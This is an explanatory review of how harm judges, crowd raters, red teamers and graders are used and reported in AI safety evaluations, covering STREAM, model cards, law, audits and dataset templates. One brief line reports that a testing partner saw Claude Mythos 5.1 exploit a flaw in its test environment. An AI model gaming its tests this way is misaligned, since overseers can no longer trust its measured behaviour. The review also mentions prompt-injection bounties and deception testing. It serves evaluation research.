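No type of judge is reliably better than the others. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human raters' majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three language models caught between 6% and 65%. In Wan and colleagues' test, however, all four versions of GPT-4o caught more harmful answers than the HarmBench classifier.

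Papers that check one judge against another often report only raw agreement. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a DeepSeek model agreed on 90.25% of 400 answers, but DeepSeek labelled as safe 26 of the 62 answers that Llama Guard flagged. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.59, and failure rates of 15.5% by Llama Guard and 12.3% by DeepSeek.

Two judges can report similar overall rates and still object to different things. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested whether chatbots become less safe when they can consult documents. They ran three guardrail models on the same answers, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The share of answers that each one flagged varied widely by topic:

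| Topic of the request | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, which probably explains why it passes nearly everything about fraud. A chatbot that readily helped with scams would look safe if ShieldGemma were the only judge. Averaged over many answers, though, the effect of consulting documents was broadly the same under all three judges, so the choice of judge mattered less for the study's main question.

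An automated judge that usually agrees with human labels can still do badly on one subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples, but it missed 11.4% of successful attacks in cybersecurity and 33% in biology, where a missed attack could be especially serious. People relabelled every disagreement without seeing the earlier labels, which is good practice, but nobody rechecked the agreements.

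Judges also disagree more about subtle harms than about obvious ones. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models whether chatbot answers were safe. For English answers to requests about violence, crime and similar topics, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. For English answers that gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although pairs of judges gave the same label 74% of the time.

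Much of that disagreement came from Claude Haiku, which labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give advice in regulated fields. A clear rule about such advice might remove this difference of policy. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini gave every answer in this group the same safety label in every language. It had also written the answers, so an auditor would want to know whether it rated its own work leniently.

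The researchers translated the answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi to see whether each judge would stay consistent. Gemini, for example, rated one Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning. Agreement between judges on the safety of advice stayed near zero in every language. The published figures for French and Farsi are identical on all six questions about advice, probably because of a copying error. Because the study has no human labels, it cannot show which judge is right.

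### Crowdworkers who consult a chatbot

Crowdworkers can ask a chatbot for the answer, so ratings collected from them may not be human judgements. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often this happens on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions.

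Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT. Even these workers seem to have used it in only about 6% of their own submissions, judging by how much the overall rate falls without them. The true figures may be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots and the researchers could not see that use.

AI use may be much more common among workers on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same short privacy survey to workers on both platforms in 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The platform is therefore worth reporting for any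 dataset collected since chatbots became common. AI use is less of a concern for Anthropic's 2022 dataset, because its collection ended before ChatGPT appeared.

The usual forms of screening do little to prevent AI use. All the workers in both of Xu and Malkin's groups had approval rates above 98%. Sehgal and colleagues' results help explain why high approval rates didn't rule out AI use, since researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 known cases in which the instructions had banned AI. A chatbot can easily pass attention checks that ask people to pick a particular option. Prolific's own detector covers only written answers, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other short answers, which are the kind harmfulness raters give.

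Preventing AI use can also have side effects. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell, but so did the quality of the data. On Prolific, they suspected four of 50 participants in the ordinary group of using AI, and none of the 50 they had asked not to use it. Such a small difference could be chance, but the request is easy to add.

In a survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had seen some that looked AI-generated. Most judged this by writing style, which is unreliable and can't show whether AI produced a rating. About 14% of the 44 kept the suspect answers and treated them like the rest.

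Raters' use of AI could make harm ratings look better than they are. Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, which raises kappa. If a project then uses their labels to check a language model judge, it is partly comparing one model with another. Neither Sehgal and colleagues nor Xu and Malkin measured this effect.

### Filters that remove dissenters

Many projects drop raters who seem careless, often because their answers differ too much from everyone else's. Suppose the majority labels 100 of 1,000 responses harmful. A careless rater who clicks "safe" every time will match the majority on 90% of the responses. A conscientious rater who flags the same 100 and another 150 will match it on only 85%. A project that drops everyone below 88% will keep the careless rater and lose the conscientious one.

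In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested such filters on two datasets whose makers had identified careless raters by other means. One was the smaller part of DICES, where 19 of the 123 raters had failed quality checks. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom had failed. They ranked the raters with three common methods: average kappa with other raters, a score called CrowdTruth that adjusts for ambiguous items, and a statistical model called MACE that estimates how often each rater answers carelessly. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters and checked which ones had been removed.

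On DICES, the filters classified raters most accurately when they removed only 2% to 4% of them (two to five people), which left most of the 19 careless raters in the data. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of raters generally moved the average answers away from those of the honest raters and often made opinions look more uniform than they were.

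The methods failed partly because they assume that careless people answer at random. Most of the careless raters gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Some of the 19 may also have been honest people whom the original checks flagged by mistake. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated raters to DICES who always gave the same answer, MACE identified them much better than average kappa did, although in principle kappa should expose such raters because it corrects for chance.

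Majority voting can erase a minority's view even if no one removes any raters. If 20% of raters belong to a group that sees a harm the others don't, about a third of five-person panels will include none of them.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated this situation with 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and five ratings per item. Majority voting and four statistical methods recovered the majority's view well, but recovered the minority's view less accurately as the groups disagreed on more items. The paper's own method estimates a separate answer for each group and treats a rating as careless only if it differs from the ratings of the rater's own group. It recovered both views fairly well, even when a quarter of the ratings were careless.

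The method assumes that each group has one true answer to each question, and the simulated raters fit that assumption. Real groups are much less uniform, as the studies of DICES and AI-generated images found, so the method could still mistake a rater who disagrees with their group for a careless one. It also requires knowing each rater's group, which few datasets record.

Outsiders can check whether a filter removed careless raters or dissenters only if the project keeps the ratings it removed. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their tests and contacted researchers who had reported removing careless raters, but found that the removed ratings had often been lost. Only DICES and the Mechanical Turk survey had all the data they needed.

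## What AI companies disclose about their red teamers and graders

AI companies publish most of their safety evidence in model reports, which no conference reviews and no submission checklist covers. A typical report covers both red teaming and benchmarks. In a benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions and a rater, called a grader, scores the answers, usually against an answer key or a rubric. Readers need to know who did the red teaming and who graded the benchmarks.

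### A standard for reporting benchmarks

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for describing benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Several of them work at METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test models, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They write that model reports look like scientific papers but often leave out basic facts about method. For example, some reports describe a model as better than the average human without identifying which humans took the test.

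STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the test and its grading, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the results of a human or other comparison, and the conclusions. A report gets half a point on a criterion for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for meeting the rest of it. Six of the criteria concern graders:

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
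|---|---|---|
| Human graders: who they were | Specific qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number, recruitment and any training |
| Human graders: how they worked | Content of the instructions, and whether graders knew who or what wrote the answers | Graders per item, and how the project settled disagreements |
| Human graders: agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as kappa, or a reason why none is suitable |
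| Automated judge: identity | The underlying model | Any fine-tuning or other changes |
| Automated judge: process | The rubric, the instructions and how it judged answers | An example prompt, and how any repeated gradings were combined |
| Automated judge: validation | Whether anyone compared it with experts or another judge, and who the experts were | An agreement statistic, or a reason for not validating the judge |

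A developer that met these criteria would answer most of the questions that dataset papers leave unanswered. But the half-point for agreement is too easy to earn, because a developer only has to state that graders agreed well. In the earlier worked example, two raters agreed on 90% of responses but on only half of the harmful ones.

A report can also earn the full point for agreement despite a serious problem with its grading. STREAM accepts Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two graders put the answers in the same order, regardless of how high their scores are. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, three microbiologists regrade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with the automated judge's. In *FUSE*, the study of chemical and biological misuse described earlier, one set of the judge's scores had a similar correlation with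 the experts' but was about 24 points higher on average.

Such a gap matters when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold. In another of the standard's examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A judge that marks every answer ten points too low would turn a true 65% into 55% and wrongly put the model below that threshold, even if the judge's scores correlated perfectly with the experts'. The microbiologists in the standard's sample answer also report no egregious errors, which would probably rule out a very large bias but not necessarily one of ten points.

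Developers can even earn full marks for an automated judge that hasn't been validated, if they explain why it hasn't. This fits the standard's purpose of rating how well developers describe their tests. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet every criterion, and that nobody should use the score to decide whether a model is safe.

Good reporting does let readers find such flaws. In the standard's example of human grading, three graders each spend an average of eight minutes per question. They disagree on 23% of questions and discuss these briefly, and the project drops the 7% of responses on which they still can't agree. If the model scored 58% on the remaining 93%, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 53.9%, if it had failed on every dropped response, to 60.9%, if it had succeeded on all of them. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether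 the model was below a threshold of 60%, and they would know this only because the developer disclosed the 7%.

Information counts towards the score only if it is in the model report itself, so a developer can score low even when the benchmark's original paper describes the graders. The rule is still reasonable, because developers often change benchmarks. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, to require open-ended answers. Multiple-choice answers need no graders, so the original paper could not have described the people or program that graded OpenAI's version.

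### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to meet it.

At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria for at least one test, and eight of those 16 were fully met. No report met the other seven. The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and individual tests did much worse:

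| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The total is apparently 23 instead of 28 because some criteria are alternatives. A test has either human graders or an automated judge, and either a human comparison group or none. If so, only three of the 23 concern the graders themselves, and a report that disclosed nothing about them could still meet 20. The total is therefore a poor guide to what a company discloses about its graders. Reed and colleagues published their judgement on each criterion, with reasons, in a separate spreadsheet, where readers can look up the ones about graders.

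The seven criteria that no report met include giving an example question, describing in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Without an example question, readers can't tell whether grading the answers required an expert. Anthropic's report, for instance, had a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, which may have asked for facts that could be graded with an answer key or for a plan that only an expert could judge.

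Two of the researchers' case studies show how missing details can change what a score means. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they picked one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a dangerous ability that the easier version had not shown.

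The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts on the same six tests, and found that the model beat the experts on three and may have matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. A model can thus appear better than experts partly because the experts took a different test, which is why, under STREAM, a report should also state how the project recruited its human comparison group and how the test conditions differed.

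All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they concede that others could reasonably score some criteria differently. Two of them first assessed most of the tests independently, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then discussed each judgement and voted in a few cases. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before settling the scores. These precautions are sensible, but the paper doesn't include an agreement statistic for the independent assessments, which developers who use human graders should report under STREAM.

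The results probably overstate how much the industry disclosed in 2025, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot about these tests. Some other companies had released no report for their main model, or too little to score. Reporting may have improved since then, and the researchers had the impression that it was becoming more detailed.

They left out red teaming because STREAM's first version doesn't cover it. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to apply to red teaming but warn that they aren't sufficient. The grader criteria would suit the people who rate the results of attacks, but they don't cover how many people attacked the model, for how long, or with what skill. Without those facts, a reader can't judge whether a failed attack is surprising. The closest STREAM comes to criteria for attackers is its criteria on human comparison groups,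 which cover recruitment and what a project did to get people's best performance.

This gap has become more important as models have reached the top of the scale on formal tests. Anthropic, for example, judged such tests insufficient to assess whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help create new biological weapons, and added red teaming and trials that measure how much the model helps people.

### How the newest reports describe testers

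Some of the newest model reports name outside organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Readers can use these names to check who works at each organisation, who pays for the work, and whether the organisation has published its own account.

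The summaries at the front of these reports, which are all that many people read, often describe testers more vaguely. Anthropic mentions red teaming of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites "external testing" in support of the company's view that the model can't yet replace its researchers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic credits one finding to an unnamed "partner". OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similarly general phrases. A developer may give details later in a report, but the summary alone leaves a wide range of possibilities:

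| Report | Description in the summary or overview | What a reader needs to know to weigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Internal and external red teaming | How many people attacked the safeguards, for how long, and with what experience |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | A "partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment | Who the partner was, and whether it could publish without permission |
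| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | "External testing" consistent with the company's conclusion | Whether the testers reached a conclusion of their own, and from what evidence |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Test requests from real use and human red teaming | Which model the red teamers attacked, and who chose the requests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | "Expert surveys and internal expert judgement" about possible attacks | How many experts took part, in which fields, and how far they disagreed |

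The fourth row matters because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles these requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 possible requests, including 50 on which both fail. If red teamers build a test from the 100 requests the older model failed on, the newer model will fail on only 50 of them and look twice as safe. A test built from the newer model's failures would instead make the older model look safer. OpenAI's comparison may well be sound, but readers can rule out this bias only if they know how the company collected the requests.

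OpenAI checked that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which is good practice but mainly shows that the company fixed known weaknesses. It also looked for new weaknesses by running further rounds of automated red teaming and having people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards. A success rate from those attempts would be better evidence than one from old attacks, if the company also described the attackers.

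Graders matter most when the differences between models are small. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. It also reports that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower on election integrity, but within the margin of error. An ordinary margin of error doesn't account for a grader that is stricter with one model than with the other, so readers would need the grader's error rates on both models to know whether the difference on illegal substances is real.

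Anthropic also pays outsiders for successful attacks. One of its system cards has a section on a live "bug bounty" for prompt injection, a type of attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Paying for success attracts skilled people and gives them a reason to persist, so it can provide stronger evidence than paying a fixed fee for each attempt. But it also makes the number of participants a poor measure of effort, since many may sign up and then do little. Hours worked or the number of serious attempts would be more informative.

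Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in model cards, such as the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). This keeps the cards short, but an auditor has to match the documents to the right version of the model. Under STREAM's single-document rule, someone who scored only the card would give no credit for grader details in the safety report.

### An outside tester's own account

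Outside testers sometimes publish details themselves. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's newest model could assist biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. These dates show that the testers had 18 days, including only a week with the updated versions, and that OpenAI had four days to act on the final report before release.

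SecureBio also describes the versions it tested, which matters because their results differed. All used the same underlying model, but some had full safeguards, one lacked the separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, and one had no biological safeguards. With the screening programs off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout.

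If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have found a perfect refusal rate and missed the weak layer underneath. The case is also good evidence that outside testing can change a model before release. The perfect score on the retest is harder to interpret, because OpenAI already knew which kind of request had caused the problem. New requests written after the fix would better test whether the model had learned to refuse the whole category.

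SecureBio's independence deserves the same scrutiny as a rater's expertise. Its virology test appeared in all three of the model reports that Reed and colleagues assessed, and two of its staff helped to write STREAM. None of this suggests that its findings are biased. Few organisations can do this work, so the same ones will keep making the tests, running them and writing the standards. A model report should therefore state who paid the testers and whether the developer could block or edit what they published.

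### What the law requires

Public disclosure about red teamers is still largely voluntary. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must describe in detail in their technical documentation, where applicable, how they organised internal or external red teaming. They must also explain how they obtained and selected their training and testing data. They must provide this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but don't have to publish it. The public gets only a summary of the training content, which mainly covers where it came from.

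Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act, and the code covers testers in more detail. Under its safety chapter, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing, and in many cases companies should also use independent outside evaluators. METR (2025) has published a template for companies' safety frameworks whose headings include qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources for those teams and independent external assessors. Under the code, companies send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. Neither the Act nor the code specifically requires an agreement statistic for raters.

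California's law on training data, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets online. It counts testing and fine-tuning as training, so it can cover red-team data. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, and any cleaning or processing. A developer could comply by stating that a dataset has "safe" and "unsafe" labels, without saying who applied them or by what rule, even though those judgements turned the text into safety data.

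A second California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Keeping that version is useful for auditing, because many researchers who want to reanalyse academic data find that nobody kept the files.

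### Reasons for withholding details

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. An example question about a weapon could teach readers something dangerous, and a full account of how testers got around a safeguard could help attackers. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Reed and colleagues add that methods for getting the best performance out of a model may be commercially valuable.

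Disclosing most facts about graders and red teamers poses little security risk. A kappa of 0.6, a panel of five graders or a total of 300 hours of attacks reveals nothing about how to make a weapon. A competitor would learn roughly how much a company spent on testing, but it could probably guess that anyway. The security argument for withholding the rubric is stronger, since a detailed account of what makes an answer dangerous can itself be dangerous. STREAM lets developers redact rubrics and example questions, or describe them briefly instead.

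Rater privacy is a better reason to withhold some personal details, especially in a small field. If a developer reports that its three graders have doctorates in virology and work at a named firm, a colleague could probably identify them, and people who know about weapons may not want to be found. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit anything likely to identify individual graders. A developer could give the graders' field and years of experience as a group and leave out the firm, but STREAM would then require it to explain the omission or lose credit.

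Some omissions are probably not deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams and outside contractors often produce parts of a model report under severe time pressure. The person writing the final text may not know how a contractor recruited its graders. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that whoever ran a test also fill in the matching parts of the template, which would take less work than finding out the details later.

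### Attestation and outside audits

When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer disclose them confidentially to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the model report. A developer who does this loses no credit for leaving the details out.

The value of such a statement depends on what the third party did. It may have confirmed only that it received a document about the graders, which would show that a record exists. Or it may have checked the graders' qualifications, read the individual ratings and recomputed the agreement statistic, which would test a claim that readers rely on. "Independently reviewed" could describe either, so a public attestation should list the checks.

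In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go much further, arguing that outside auditors should verify developers' safety claims using non-public information, including internal records and staff interviews, and should examine the whole company as well as individual models. They reason that public documents can't be enough, because many relevant details should stay confidential and because companies shouldn't assess themselves. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. A reporting template would not have exposed this, since a company that falsifies a test can also enter the false results in the template.

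Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more internal information and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. The researchers recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, in the near term, for those closest to the state of the art. For a red-team dataset, the first two levels might differ in whether an auditor reads the developer's description of its raters or sees the ratings.

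The proposal also treats audit findings as temporary. Each would come with the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse when one of them no longer held. This suits automated judges, because a judge's error rates measured on one model's answers might not hold for the next model. A new release should therefore trigger a new check.

If companies adopted the proposal, it would presumably bring more business to some of its authors, who work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Auditors who depend on developers for their income may also hesitate to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger, and recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that a separate body oversee the auditors. They also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

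Confidential audits also give outsiders only the auditor's conclusions. By contrast, when Anthropic released its 2022 attacks with a code for each red teamer, anyone could reanalyse them, including people who disagreed with the company about what counts as harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one attempt at a compromise, with a redacted public version and a section on the scope of the redactions. Developers could be more open about raters and red teamers, because so little of that information is dangerous. They could publish how many people took part, their fields of expertise, the hours they worked and how often they agreed, and reserve confidential review for rubrics, identities and the most hazardous transcripts.

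## Documentation templates and what they ask about raters

Developers would not have to invent a format to publish how many raters they used, what expertise the raters had and how much they agreed. Since 2018, researchers have written several templates for describing datasets, and some include detailed questions about raters. None of the five main templates was designed with attacks on chatbots in mind.

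### Datasheets and data statements

Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet with each component to explain how it behaves and what it is for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing the same for data. The concern was that developers who don't know a dataset's limits may train a model on it that fails for some people. One of the paper's examples is commercial software that identified gender almost perfectly for lighter-skinned men but was wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

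*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in a datasheet. The one most relevant to raters is about who took part in collecting the data, such as students or crowdworkers, and how they were paid. Others are about whether anyone labelled the data, how the procedures were validated, whether there are known errors or redundancies, and whether the "raw" data was kept. A careful author could answer these by reporting a kappa and linking to the individual ratings. But "crowdworkers, at $15 an hour" would fully answer the question about workers, and no question mentions expertise, instructions or agreement.

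Gebru and colleagues don't expect one list of questions to suit every field, and note that a language dataset may also need to record labellers' native language or socioeconomic status. They warn that a datasheet isn't proof of what a dataset contains.

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, also in 2018, specifically for language data. They modelled these on the descriptions of participants in social and medical research, which help readers judge whether a result applies to other people. The template separates "speakers", who produced the text, from "annotators", who labelled it, and covers the demographics of both. The original version also includes annotators' training in linguistics or another relevant discipline.

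McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, revised the template after a workshop where 38 practitioners from 16 countries tried it on 29 datasets. The new version has 15 parts instead of nine. One part covers any older datasets that a project drew on, and readers of BeaverTails would have learned from a full answer that crowdworkers wrote many of its questions. No part deals specifically with agreement among raters. The part on "capture quality" covers technical faults, such as dead links and errors in scanned text, not careless raters.

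Workshop participants interviewed one another about their datasets, and McMillan-Major and colleagues found that an outsider's questions were effective at drawing out useful detail. One participant recommended drafting the statement while creating the dataset, because some facts are harder to find later. Belz and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote to authors who had changed jobs and whose files nobody had kept.

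### Data Cards and CrowdWorkSheets

Datasheets can be hard to read for the lawyers, product managers and others who make decisions about data. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a more readable template, developed over two years with 12 teams at a large technology company. When the researchers asked 30 of the company's experts for examples of excellent documentation, the experts couldn't think of any, but they quickly came up with bad ones.

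Of the five templates, Data Cards collect the most facts about raters. Authors state how many raters there were, how many judged each item, whether they were experts, and what languages they spoke. The template also has fields for the instructions, the rule for settling disagreements, any "golden questions" with known answers, and a description of anyone who checked the labels afterwards.

A weakness of the expertise question for safety data is that its options ("professional", "trained for task" and "no training provided") don't specify a field. The full-time labellers who rated BeaverTails could reasonably tick "professional", although none of their listed qualifications concerned drugs or weapons. Inter-rater reliability is also only one of several quality measures the template suggests, so an author could give an accuracy figure instead. The online version, Google Research's *The Data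 Cards Playbook*, asks for separate counts of human and algorithmic labels. For WildGuardMix, these counts would show how much of the labelling GPT-4 did.

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) object that projects treat crowdworkers as interchangeable. Their template has 25 questions, including what "precise instructions" raters received, what platform the project used, what it paid, and whether it sought out or excluded certain perspectives. Other questions cover how the project assessed quality, whether it analysed patterns of disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the final labels.

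Díaz and colleagues advise projects to consider both formal training and lived experience, but none of the 25 questions directly covers what raters knew about the subject. That knowledge can cause rating errors. In one study they cite, medical experts were more likely than lay people to wrongly say that a text stated a medical relation, because they already knew the relation was true. A chemist could similarly fill in a missing step from memory and rate a useless recipe as usable, unless told to judge only what was written.

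The paper includes an imaginary project that labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team excludes raters who rate as non-toxic tweets that the researchers consider obviously toxic, removes answers that took too little time, and assumes that any remaining careless answers are random. Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is often wrong, since most careless raters in their data answered like everyone else. But readers can challenge the assumption because the team recorded it in the completed template.

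### Croissant, and the limits of free text

All these templates produce prose, which programs cannot easily search or compare. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by extending Croissant, a format that helps search engines find datasets and lets software load them. Six of the extension's 20 fields are about labelling. They cover the labelling procedure, the platform, how individual ratings became final labels, the number of ratings per item, the raters' demographics, and any software that did the labelling. The extension has no separate field for raters' expertise or for an agreement statistic.

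Nineteen of the 20 fields hold free text, including the one for the number of ratings per item. A program can therefore detect whether a dataset has an entry about its raters, but can't reliably compare entries or calculate anything from them.

Some filled fields in the paper's own examples are incomplete or appear to be wrong. The entry for DICES gives the raters' gender, generation and ethnicity, and how many other raters the project removed for poor work, but its "platform" field, "Crowdworker annotators with task specific UI", doesn't name the platform. The entry for ROOTS, a large collection of text for training language models, states under bias that the dataset has safety ratings for each conversation. That sentence almost certainly belongs in the DICES entry.

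Gebru and colleagues oppose automated documentation because they want authors to think about their data as they write, and McMillan-Major and colleagues agree. Pushkarna and colleagues suggest a sensible division of labour in which programs produce the statistical summaries, which they often do more accurately than people, and people explain decisions. For example, a script could calculate kappa and the number of ratings per person, while someone on the project explains why a rater was excluded.

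The table sets the five templates against the four kinds of information that dataset papers often omit, and adds a column for individual ratings.

| Template | Who the raters were | Expertise and instructions | Agreement | Quality control | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Type of worker and pay | Not asked | Not asked | How the project validated its procedures; known errors | Whether it kept the "raw" data |
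| Data statements | Demographics | Relevant training | No part of its own | No part of its own | No part of its own |
| Data Cards | Number, type, language, location, gender | Expert or not; training; summary of instructions | One of several suggested measures | Selection, golden questions, adjudication, later checks | Number per item, not the ratings themselves |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Demographics, platform, pay | Exact instructions; expertise only in the advice | Whether anyone analysed disagreement | How the project defined and assessed quality | How they relate to the final labels |
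| Croissant extension | Demographics, platform | Labelling procedure, in free text | Disagreement, in free text | In free text | Number per item; how they became labels |

No single template covers all four omissions well, but an author could cover them by combining Data Cards' questions about expertise and agreement with CrowdWorkSheets' questions about instructions and individual answers.

### Testing whether labels last

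A template describes one round of rating, but people may label the same items differently a year later. Inel and colleagues propose a scorecard with five measures, two of which require a project to collect its ratings again:

- **Agreement** is Krippendorff's alpha among the raters in one round.
- **Variability** shows how widely the answers to each item spread. For categories, the measure runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when the answers divide evenly.
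- **Power analysis** estimates how many raters are enough. A program repeatedly draws random panels of each size and finds the smallest size at which alpha stops moving much between draws.
- **Stability** is how closely the combined labels from two rounds match, usually as a rank correlation.
- **Cross-replication reliability** is the agreement between raters in different rounds. If it is close to the agreement within each round, the two groups are judging alike. If it is much lower, each group may be consistent but apply a different standard.

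The formula for variability, with *k* categories, is:

variability = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the squared shares)

If ten raters choose between "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" and split 9–1–0, the disagreement score is 0.27, which Inel and colleagues class as low. A 6–2–2 split gives 0.84, which is high, although the majority label for both items would be "safe".

Inel and colleagues applied the scorecard to nine existing datasets, none of them about chatbot safety. In five of them, raters had picked out the concepts relevant to a news video. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was only 0.25 to 0.44, but the average relevance scores from rounds at least three months apart had rank correlations of 0.85 or more. Averages can be stable even when individual raters disagree, because averaging over 15 raters cancels much of the noise. Some raters may also have taken part in more than one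 round, which would make the scores look more stable.

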